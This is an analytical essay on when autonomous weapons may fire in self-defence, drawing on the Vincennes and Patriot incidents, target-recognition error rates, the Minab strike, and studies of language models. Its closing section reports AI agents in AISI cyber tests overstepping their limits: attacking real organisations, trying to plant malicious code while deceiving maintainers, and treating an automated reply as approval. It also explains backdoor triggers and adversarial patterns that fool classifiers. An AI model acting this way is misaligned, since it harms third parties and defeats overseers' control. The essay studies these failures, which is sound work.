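Only two of these signs, the identification signal and the altitude, were mistakes of fact. According to Crowe, the ship's radar and weapons system, Aegis, had collected accurate data. The sailor reported the altitude wrongly, three others shared his belief that the plane was descending, and investigators never established why. The inquiry's findings therefore do not support Leys's use of the case as a warning about computer glitches.

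Poor design partly caused the false identification. The device that reads identification signals picks them up from a set distance, which an operator must adjust by hand to follow a moving target. The operator had set it to the airport area, so it may have picked up another aircraft's signal. One officer suggested that the plane might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

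Better displays or more automation might have prevented both mistakes. Crowe suggested that the main screen could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But he argued that accurate information probably wouldn't have saved the plane. Without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile". An attacker might send a civilian signal or none at all, and might fly in an air corridor to confuse its target. A plane nine miles away at that height could still attack, even if it had been climbing until then. If Crowe was right, a machine with perfect readings and the same rule would also have fired.

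By this reasoning, answering the radio was almost the only way the airliner could show that it was harmless. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the ship's crew called four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot was most likely to respond.

Crowe had reasons to defend the captain, and his first public account of the shootdown had been wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe's later claim that the altitude hardly mattered is convenient and impossible to test. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds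 before the decision to fire, and Crowe conceded that it might have confirmed a decision already forming.

He is a better witness to how the navy meant its rule to work, and concluded that the captain "did what his nation expected of him". The crew treated an unknown aircraft as hostile until they had evidence otherwise, the reverse of what the ICRC presumes in cases of doubt. A programmer who writes a self-defence rule has to choose one of these defaults for every contact the software can't identify.

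### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system was close to being a machine that used force only in response to attacks. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries' two tasks were to shoot down ballistic missiles and to protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft.

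The batteries fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly fighters, one American and one British, killing three airmen, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported. The system had classed one aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

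The board wrote that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several failings. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by sending a coded query and waiting for a reply performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries got little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The batteries operated largely automatically, and the army had trained their operators to trust the software. Leys cites a television investigation that found an operator had only seconds to override the system once it displayed an incoming ballistic missile.

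The wrong classifications and the failures of the identification equipment were machine errors. People had made the other mistakes earlier, when they set up the batteries for a barrage of missiles and used them where many of their own aircraft were flying. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 sorties. But the eleven targets were nine missiles and two aircraft, so nearly one in five was friendly. When real attacks are rare, even a very low error rate can mean that a large share of the targets are friendly.

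This weakens Kleczkowska's assurance about missile defences. She is right that a state may intercept an incoming missile, but its legal right to do so depends on there being a missile, not on a software report of one.

More automation might have helped aboard the cruiser Vincennes, where the crew misread good data, but it would not have helped the Patriot operators, who had a wrong classification and little to check it against.

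### Two defensive systems facing each other

In a third incident, an American pilot thought he was defending himself when he attacked a friendly Patriot battery, which he believed was an enemy missile system. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked his plane and that he bombed a radar in response.

Two machines could get into the same kind of fight without either malfunctioning. Suppose two states patrol a disputed stretch of sea with uncrewed gunboats that may fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. Both governments define hostile intent as an armed craft coming within 2 km at more than 25 knots, with its gun trained on the boat, after ignoring a warning.

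1. The eastern boat turns at 30 knots to get round a long drifting net. Its new course takes it straight towards the western boat, which is 3 km away and barely moving. Its gun is already trained on the western boat because its designers had it keep the nearest armed craft covered.
2. The western boat sends a radio warning. Nobody has programmed the eastern boat to answer.
3. About 65 seconds later, the eastern boat crosses the 2 km line. It now meets every condition for hostile intent, and the western boat fires.
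4. The eastern boat detects the shells. They are plainly a hostile act, so it fires back.
5. Two more western boats detect an attack on their own side, which their rule allows them to answer, and they open fire too.

Both sides have followed the rule at every step. The western boat recorded an armed craft racing in and ignoring a warning, and the eastern boat recorded the other side firing first. Both records are accurate, and an engineer could find nothing broken on either boat. Only the first shot is open to dispute, because every later one responds to a real attack.

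Human crews might have made the same mistake, though a sailor on the western boat might have seen the net. Leys compares such chains of reactions to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another cut the Dow Jones share index by about 10% within minutes. He knew of no such chain between weapons when he wrote in 2020. The comparison understates the danger from weapons, since stock exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards.

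Leys's article opens with a case in which a submarine crew came close to using a nuclear weapon in mistaken self-defence. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its commanders for two days, the temperature aboard had reached 45°C, and the crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. Its officers had authority to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow. According to Leys, the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent because he didn't believe the submarine was under attack.

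The officers on B-59 were arguing about self-defence, but they had no way of knowing what the explosions meant. A microphone would have recorded several blasts close to the hull. Software that counted nearby explosions as a hostile act would have permitted firing a torpedo, as would an officer who shared the crew's fear.

An enemy could also provoke a machine on purpose. Leys imagines an armed group putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school. A drone that homes in on radar might then fire the first shot. If nobody else had recorded the signal, the strike would destroy the evidence of why the drone fired.

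### Who would have gone to war?

A fight between two boats can draw in their governments. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) asks who would have gone to war if a machine had started the fighting. He imagines a system that a state leaves running in peacetime to look for threats from armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent attack, determines that diplomacy can't prevent it, and immediately kills or captures the people responsible, keeping civilian casualties as low as possible. The state's officials may hear about the operation, but too late to change it.

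When an autonomous system starts a war, nobody with the authority to start one has chosen to, even if everything else goes as well as it could. Traditional just war theory gives that authority to a legitimate body, usually a state that represents its citizens. Phillips explains that this gives people a chance to stop a bad war. The citizens in whose name a state fights can object, and so can the people it claims to be helping, as Kuwaitis could have done before the Gulf War of 1991. But neither group can object to a war that begins before anyone has heard of the threat.

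One reply is that the state authorised the system in advance, so the system acts for the state. Phillips answers that philosophers who favour such machines can't easily use this reply, because they imagine the machines as impartial enforcers of the law, not as instruments of a government's political will. This is a fair point against those philosophers, but a defence ministry could still say that it switched the system on to protect the country.

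Another reply is that authority shouldn't matter if the war is just in every other respect. Phillips finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. Defenders of the traditional authority requirement answer that objections from citizens and from the people a war is supposed to help are good evidence that it is unjust, so a system that leaves no time for these objections will tend to start worse wars. Phillips concludes that weapons that start wars on their own can't meet the present requirement, but he leaves open whether it should change.

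His argument is strong against a system that strikes first. It is much weaker against a gun that destroys an incoming missile, because the other side has already chosen to attack and the government can still decide what to do next. A system that fires back at a launcher on foreign soil is a harder case, because its shot may widen the fighting before any minister hears of it.

Kleczkowska addresses the legal side of Phillips's question. She argues that if a weapon's conduct counts as the state's, its first strike shows that the state intended to start a conflict, and the state takes on all the duties that follow. She would excuse the state only for a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon's data.

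Leys interprets the law more strictly. The International Court of Justice has called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", so on his reading a reasonable mistake does not count as self-defence, though he notes that some scholars leave room for a state's own perception. Rules of engagement require only a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. A captain or a machine could therefore follow the rules exactly and still put its country in breach of the UN Charter. In the gunboat example, the western state would have breached the Charter in this way, because the eastern boat was only avoiding a net.

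Leys expects a state in that position to deny that the weapon's act was an act of the state. He sees some value in this, because leaders who can blame a fault in the weapon may find it easier to back down. He also discusses legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal that states pay compensation for such mistakes without accepting moral blame.

More controversially, Leys suggests that a low-level attack by a machine, with no commander directly involved, might count as something like a local border clash. The attacking state would be responsible for the damage, but its opponent would have no right to use force in self-defence. This might calm some crises, but it would also help a government that wanted to attack and deny it, because the victim might have to show that a person had ordered the attack before it could lawfully respond. Leys acknowledges that armed forces have reasons to hide how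 much authority their systems have.

### Proposed safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to let a machine fire without a person's approval only at incoming munitions. Kleczkowska would require approval for strikes made before an attack, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control even over missile defence. In the gunboat example, an officer ashore with a working video link would have had about a minute to notice the net.

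A person did approve the shot that destroyed Flight 655. Approval is useful only if the person has the time and means to check what the system reports, and Rogers had neither in the middle of a gunfight. Some objects also don't fit the categories neatly. An explosive drone is a munition, but on radar it may look much like a drone carrying a camera.

Limiting a weapon's range would give it fewer opportunities to make this mistake. A gun that can fire unaided only at objects within a kilometre or two can't hit a launcher far across a border or an airliner nine miles away. But the defenders also get fewer chances to stop a real attack. Rogers wanted to fire early enough to have time for a second attempt and to stay outside the range of the weapons the plane might be carrying. A short range therefore suits guns that stop missiles at the last moment much better than a system that has to stop the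 aircraft that launch them.

Leys proposes that swarms of uncrewed weapons should not fire until they have been attacked. If a missile radar locks on to a swarm of drones over a disputed border, the drones may dodge but may not fire until the missile has exploded, even if waiting is likely to destroy 5 to 10% of them. This rule would have prevented the fight between the gunboats, because the western boat would have waited for an attack that never came. The rule depends on Arkin's observation that an army can accept losing a robot. Leys sensibly allows the machines to fire first when human life is at risk, but with that exception the rule would not have restrained a crewed ship like the Vincennes.

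He also wants to stop weapons from fighting on after a ceasefire. An uncrewed submarine could receive a very simple radio signal confirming that the war was still going on. If the submarine received no confirmation for, say, 72 hours, it would stop hunting enemy ships and fire only at an immediate threat. This would prevent many pointless attacks, but the submarine would still have to infer whether an approaching destroyer was such a threat. Leys would require any weapon that fires pre-emptively to transmit its data first, so that investigators could later check its reasons.

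Warnings are easy to give but work only if the right people can hear them. A ship could call an unknown plane on air traffic control frequencies, and a designer could stop counting silence as a sign of hostility. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for friendly aircraft returning from missions. Flight 655 was in a civilian air corridor, but Crowe gave this little weight because such corridors covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker could hide in one. Corridors can protect aircraft only if armed forces don't fire on planes inside them and accept that an enemy might occasionally use one to get close.

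## How well machines tell lawful targets from everyone else

A safe corridor keeps harmless aircraft away from a weapon that might misidentify them. How much a commander needs such precautions depends on how often the weapon makes that mistake and how many harmless people or objects it examines for every real target. A manufacturer's test can't establish that ratio, because it changes from place to place.

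### Rare targets and false positives

Suppose a town of 10,000 people includes 50 fighters whom the law allows an army to attack. A drone examines everyone, and its software flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 civilians. It therefore flags about 47 fighters and 199 civilians, so only about one in five of the people it flags is a fighter.

The general formula is short. Let p be the share of fighters among the people the drone examines, s the share of fighters it flags, and f the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). The table keeps s at 95% and the number of people at 10,000:

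| Place | p | f | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.5% | 2% | about 47 | 199 | 19% |
| Same town, better software | 0.5% | 0.1% | about 47 | 10 | 83% |
| Front line, half the people fighters | 50% | 2% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The first and last rows describe the same software, which becomes far more reliable when a commander moves it from the town to the front line. This is a good argument for the ICRC's limits on where autonomous weapons operate. Unlike a system at the front line, the Patriot batteries in Iraq had few missiles to find and many friendly aircraft overhead.

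None of this is visible in a single accuracy figure. The software classifies 98% of people in the town correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would score 99.5%.

For 95% of the flags in the town to be right, the software would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 4,000. Even if it made no mistakes in testing, testers would have to try it on about 12,000 civilians, chosen at random from people like those in the town, to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. A second look by the drone would probably correct only some mistakes, because a man carrying a length of pipe looks much the same five seconds later. The share of civilians wrongly flagged both times would fall to 0.04% if the two looks were independent.

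Restricting attacks to aggressors can make a larger share of the system's flags wrong. Suppose "aggressor" means someone who is attacking right now, and only five of the 50 fighters are. At the same error rates, about one flag in 43 would be right. Muzzle flashes are easier to recognise than fighters, so the error rate should be lower, but it would have to be ten times lower to bring the share of correct flags back to one in five.

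### Why software does worse in the field

Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that developers usually train the software on a random part of one collection of labelled pictures and test it on the rest. This measures how well the software handles more pictures of the same kind. If an army took all its pictures on a training range in summer, the test can't show how well the software works in snow. Colijn and Podar warn that accuracy also falls as a war goes on and conditions drift away from the training data, for example because soldiers change their uniforms. Their paper is a short piece of advocacy with no measurements of its own, but the problem is familiar in civilian machine learning.

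Armies also have less data for training AI than civilian companies do. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarcer than labelled pictures of dogs. Developers make up the shortfall by using public datasets they haven't checked, adapting models trained by others, or paying outsiders to label data. The Pentagon, for example, has used gig workers to label data for its drones.

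A gig worker can probably label a tank correctly, but a fighter in civilian clothes can't be identified by sight. His label has to come from intelligence, and it may record only that someone once suspected him. Suppose analysts label 1,000 men as fighters because each telephoned a known commander, but 300 of them are civilians, such as cousins, shopkeepers or doctors. Software trained on those labels will learn to recognise people who telephone commanders. If its developers test it against the same analysts' labels, flagging those civilians will count as correct, so the software could agree with the analysts 95% of the time even though nearly a third of the men it flagged were civilians.

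Labels for "aggressor" would be worse, because no court has decided which of thousands of people were morally responsible for a wrongful threat. A developer who needed examples would have to get them from one side's intelligence officers.

Automatic targeting also misses real targets. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He was describing his experience, not reporting a measured rate. Missed targets don't directly harm bystanders, but a unit whose drones miss half their targets will be tempted to lower the certainty the software requires, and the software will then mistake more tractors for tanks.

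### Patterns that fool software

Camouflage hides things from people as well as machines. An enemy can also design a pattern that looks harmless or meaningless to a person but that software classifies as something else.

Kwik's best-known example is a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017. Anyone could see that it was a turtle, but the researchers had given it a pattern that Google's image classifier associated with rifles and that no person would notice. The classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when the researchers turned it round or upside down. That score would have passed a minimum certainty of 85%, so a threshold like the one in Arkin's governor can't reliably screen out a pattern made to score highly.

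Soldiers could use such patterns to avoid being targeted. Kwik describes uniform patches that would make an autonomous system class the wearer as a civilian, and the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* shows a T-shirt that stops a detector from noticing its wearer. An army could also use a pattern to create false targets. Kwik imagines one that makes a weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. He proposes that in some cases legal responsibility should pass from the weapon's user to whoever deployed the pattern, depending on who could foresee the harm. That might deter some armies from using these patterns, but it would not make the weapon better at identifying targets.

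An enemy who can tamper with the training data can also add a few examples that teach the software to respond in a particular way to a chosen trigger. In one experiment Kwik cites, researchers trained handwriting-recognition software to read any number as "8" whenever a single extra pixel appeared in the bottom right-hand corner of the image. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such a trigger, because the testers don't know to include it. If a fleet of drones runs on the same model, one trigger could affect all of them at once.

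These demonstrations involved laboratory programs and civilian products. The closest to a field trial that Kwik describes was in 2019, when the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in the broadcast on a roadside screen and set off the windscreen wipers of passing Teslas. To fool a weapon, an enemy would have to find a pattern that worked against that army's software, perhaps by capturing a drone, and that still worked at a distance and through dust. This is harder than fooling a classifier in a laboratory, but the enemy has a strong reason to keep trying, and ordinary accuracy tests don't include an adversary trying to fool the software.

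### What has happened in use

The American military's Maven Smart System gives some idea of how recognition software compares with people. Built by the data company Palantir, it combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals to help staff find and rank targets. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

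By those figures, the software made two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts, who got about one object in six wrong. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so newer versions of the software may do better. They also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so nobody can use them in the formula above to calculate how many civilians Maven would flag in a town. Analysts also see less in fog, so a fair test would give them and the software the same poor images.

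Maven was also in use on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Military Times gives a total of at least 168, from UN and Iranian officials. Reporters have reconstructed much of what went wrong:

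- The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's study of satellite images found that a wall had cut it off from the base by 2016.
- Pictures from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reported.
- An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targets. Later reviews did not correct that database either.
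- In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, which left little time for checks. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to notice old or conflicting intelligence, and it did not.

Much of this account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's investigation. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. The officials said that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Earlier, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that people were at fault. The two accounts are largely compatible, since people let the database go out of date and then trusted software to catch the mistake. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and Zee News found no evidence that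 Maven had malfunctioned.

Minab is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't show that AI decided on the strike. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to coordinates somebody had given them. Accounts also differ on AI's role in choosing targets. Military Times wrote that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

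The case is much stronger evidence about labels. The database still listed that piece of land as "military" years after this had stopped being true. An autonomous weapon that took its target list from the same database would have had the same error.

It also supports Sari's proposal that a weapon should check its target in flight. A weapon that compared the live picture with its instructions might have detected the playground and aborted the strike. But its designers would first have had to train it to recognise a playground from above and to treat one as a reason to stop. After Minab, Palantir developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might rule it out.

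One strike isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Even if planners had been right about 99% of those first 1,000 targets, they would have been wrong about ten. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders have no official figure for how often the planners were wrong, or for how often slower checking without Maven would have been wrong.

### Choosing targets from written facts

Armed forces are also trying out language models (programs like ChatGPT that read and produce text) to suggest plans and targets. Two recent studies tested whether such models choose lawful targets. Both gave the models written descriptions of each scene, so they did not test whether a model can tell a hospital from a barracks in a picture.

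Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air war between invented countries, 30 with each of three models. In every run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes, five each on military targets, mixed-use targets such as a port or a power station, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each strike's effect on civilians was explicitly described in the menu.

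Every model chose some civilian targets:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run | Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two in three | 3.47 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | about one in three | 1.50 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one in six | 0.90 | 0% | 12.7% |

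Across the three models, the share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5% early in a run to 25.3% late in it. Drinkall didn't study the models' reasons, but every country received a summary of events so far before each turn, so the model was reading about a much worse war late in a run than early in it. A test that asks a model only one question would have missed most of these strikes.

The first column makes the models' individual choices look worse than they were, because a single civilian strike counted against the whole run. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, with six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns. If the countries used all of them, even Llama chose a civilian target only about once in 70 actions. That is still far too often for a weapon, since even a small error rate adds up when a system makes many choices.

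Drinkall acknowledges that making strikes half of the options on the menu may have encouraged aggression. The study has no human players for comparison, and its models were general-purpose ones not adapted for military use. In the scenario, Oceana started the war with a surprise attack on its neighbour, so Drinkall could have compared the aggressor's choices with the victim's, but compared models and regions instead.

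In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model wrote its own plan of action instead of choosing from a list of options, which could have steered it towards a strike. Three experts in military law wrote checklists of what a lawful plan would have to respect in each scenario, and three language models marked the plans against them.

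In the table, "compliance" is the share of these legal constraints that a model's plans met, and "refusal" is the share of scenarios it declined to answer. The last three models are small enough to run on a laptop.

| Model | Compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
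| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The large commercial models mostly erred on close questions of proportionality. The small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals with no sign that they had taken the hospitals' legal protection into account.

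Li and colleagues say that refusing military questions is completely unconnected with obeying the law, but their results don't support so strong a claim. The three models that refused most often also complied best with the law, and the three small models came last on both measures. Among the top three, however, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude and complied slightly less. The commercial models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Their refusals seem to have depended on how sensitive the subject was. A buyer who took a model's reluctance to discuss war as a sign that it would obey the law could easily choose the wrong model.

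Li and colleagues attribute most violations to models failing to notice that a legal rule applied. Their evidence is that models that mentioned the relevant rules more often also broke fewer of them. This doesn't prove the point, because a stronger model would probably do better at both. In the five models that could work through a problem in writing before answering, doing so raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which fits the explanation. The explanation fits Drinkall's results much less well, because some models chose the refugee camp even though the menu identified it as one.

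The marking is the weakest part of the study. The three models that judged the answers, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also being tested. Li and colleagues compared their judgments with those of human experts on 27 scenarios and found that they agreed in 85% to 93% of cases. Errors of that size could easily account for the 3.5-point gap between the top two models, but not for the gap of more than 35 points between the large models and the small ones.

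The researchers also removed some of the information, to make the test more like a real battlefield. This time they scored the plans from 0 to 1 for tactical quality, not legality. Claude's score fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing and 0.52 when 60% were. Contradictory reports lowered it more, to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the facts. Models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to focus on whatever information was left, so a model with no details about the terrain or nearby civilians might simply compare troop numbers. A soldier who follows the ICRC's presumption would treat missing information about civilians as a reason to hold fire.

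The difference between large and small models matters most for a weapon that has to work alone. The better models run in data centres, so a drone could use one only while its radio link held. The small models that might fit on board broke most of the legal constraints and took nearly half a minute to answer on a powerful laptop. Li and colleagues compressed these small models to save memory, which made them somewhat faster, but they respected far fewer of the constraints. After compression, Llama 3.2 3B took about 17 seconds to produce a plan and respected 7.5% of the constraints.

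## Whether an AI system keeps to the limits it is given

Li and colleagues tested whether language models write lawful plans, but a system could write a lawful plan and then not follow it. Unlike a mine's spring, a system that plans its own actions has many options, and if a rule obstructs its task, it may do something the rule's writers didn't foresee. The closest measurements of how often this happens come from tests in which researchers told software agents to attack certain computer networks, and the agents sometimes attacked others.

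### Forbidding an action or changing the goal

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much a ban on aggression would achieve. Sceptics argue that if designers block every use of force that would help a system reach its goal, the system will pursue that goal by the next best method, such as manipulating people, and may succeed almost as quickly. They therefore think designers should work on giving the system good goals, because a ban would barely slow down a system with bad ones.

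Others reply that this argument assumes every capable system is mainly an optimiser, one that always takes the action that best serves its goal. Designers could instead build a system mainly to respect boundaries, and it would pursue goals only incidentally and within those boundaries.

The difference between an optimiser and a system built around boundaries matters most when the rule has gaps. An optimiser takes the most effective action that the rule doesn't forbid. If the rule omits some harmful action, the optimiser may well choose that one, because actions that closely resemble the forbidden ones are often nearly as effective. A system built around boundaries would have to avoid those actions too, or stop and ask when it was unclear whether the rule covered them.

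Suppose a guard robot has orders to keep a depot's entrance clear and to use force only against aggressors. A crowd is blocking the gate, but nobody has attacked. A robot that optimises for a clear entrance could drive at the crowd until someone threw a stone. That person would count as an aggressor, so the robot's orders would permit force. Its designer could add a rule against provocation, but would have to define provocation, and that rule could also have gaps.

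Critics of both camps say that the boundary is hard to specify, because what people call aggression depends on social norms about rights and consent. A surgeon and a knife attacker, for example, may make the same cut. One attempt to avoid this problem treated force that a victim could resist as a separate and less serious matter. But if a woman hands over her passwords because a man is pointing a gun at her, most people would call the threat aggression, even though she could, strictly speaking, have refused. It is also unclear whose strength of will should set the standard for what a victim could resist. A system would therefore need a good understanding of human relations to apply the ban, so the ban does not avoid the difficulty of teaching it human values.

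This last objection is weaker for a weapon with a short list of permitted targets. A system doesn't need a theory of consent to attack only military radars inside a marked area. Researchers have some evidence on the narrower question of whether a system would stay within such a list.

### The runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well AI models can attack computer networks. It gives a language model software tools and a simulated network to break into, then lets it work for many steps without a person choosing each one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one such challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the simulated networks and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

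In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the people who maintained it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. AISI's figures break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
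| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

No such action occurred in 112 of the 122 runs, but about one in five Mythos 5 runs had at least one. That rate is uncertain because the runs affected one another. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left behind. In a fleet of drones that share information, one drone's breach could likewise make breaches by the others more likely.

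The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and lack of classifiers.

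He is right that ordinary users don't get the models in this form, so the results are little help in estimating how often a commercial product would misbehave. But a test of self-restraint has to remove the filters to show what the model does when nothing stops it. Some agents also went outside the permitted scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. A careful employee with a list of permitted targets would assume that everything else was forbidden, but some of the agents behaved as if anything not mentioned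 was allowed. Arkin's governor has a safer default because it blocks any shot that no rule requires, and a programmer can check that default by reading the code. A language model's default depends on what it learned in training, so testers have to find it by experiment.

AISI's explanation of the incident supports part of the sceptics' case. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it kept looking for ways to reach a difficult goal, and some of them involved deception. Yet 34 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and all 44 runs by the other five models had no unsanctioned actions. Either the other five models were better at respecting the boundary, or they were less able to find a way to benefit from crossing it. The number of runs can't show which explanation is right.

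Anthropic describes a different kind of failure in its own tests. In four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed them and found no other case as severe, though a reviewer other than a Claude model would have been more convincing. Much of the fault lay with what people had told the model about its surroundings. An armed drone wrongly told that it was on a firing range could kill people even if it was trying to follow its orders.

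### Opposite results for the same model

AISI then deliberately tested for this behaviour, this time in a simulation where no real system was at risk. It published the results on 28 September 2026, according to its list of posts. It mainly tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs.

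OpenAI had already run its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, gives the results. Both tests included the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack on an out-of-scope target | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |

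Astra kept to its limits better than Sol in OpenAI's test, but worse in AISI's. Both results could be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to exceed their limits. OpenAI based its test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model may stop crossing the kind of boundary its makers have recently studied and still cross others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI added this warning on 9 September, before AISI published its result.

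Sol's low figure in AISI's test also needs careful interpretation, because AISI counted completed attacks and a model that tried and failed could still score well. Astra is a much more capable attacker than Sol. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another AISI test, in which Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. That test measured skill, and the models were permitted to attack the network. But it suggests that some older systems may seem restrained partly because they can't do much harm.

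AISI also tried to make Astra's limit clearer with new instructions that permitted attacks only on local systems named in a list. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model justified some attacks by saying they were not dangerous or not forbidden.

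Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the two older models in the test did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a weapon, asking for permission would be an improvement only if the system always treated silence or an unclear answer as a refusal. A drone with a failing radio link might receive only an automatic acknowledgement, and its designers would have to make sure that it never treated this as an order to fire.

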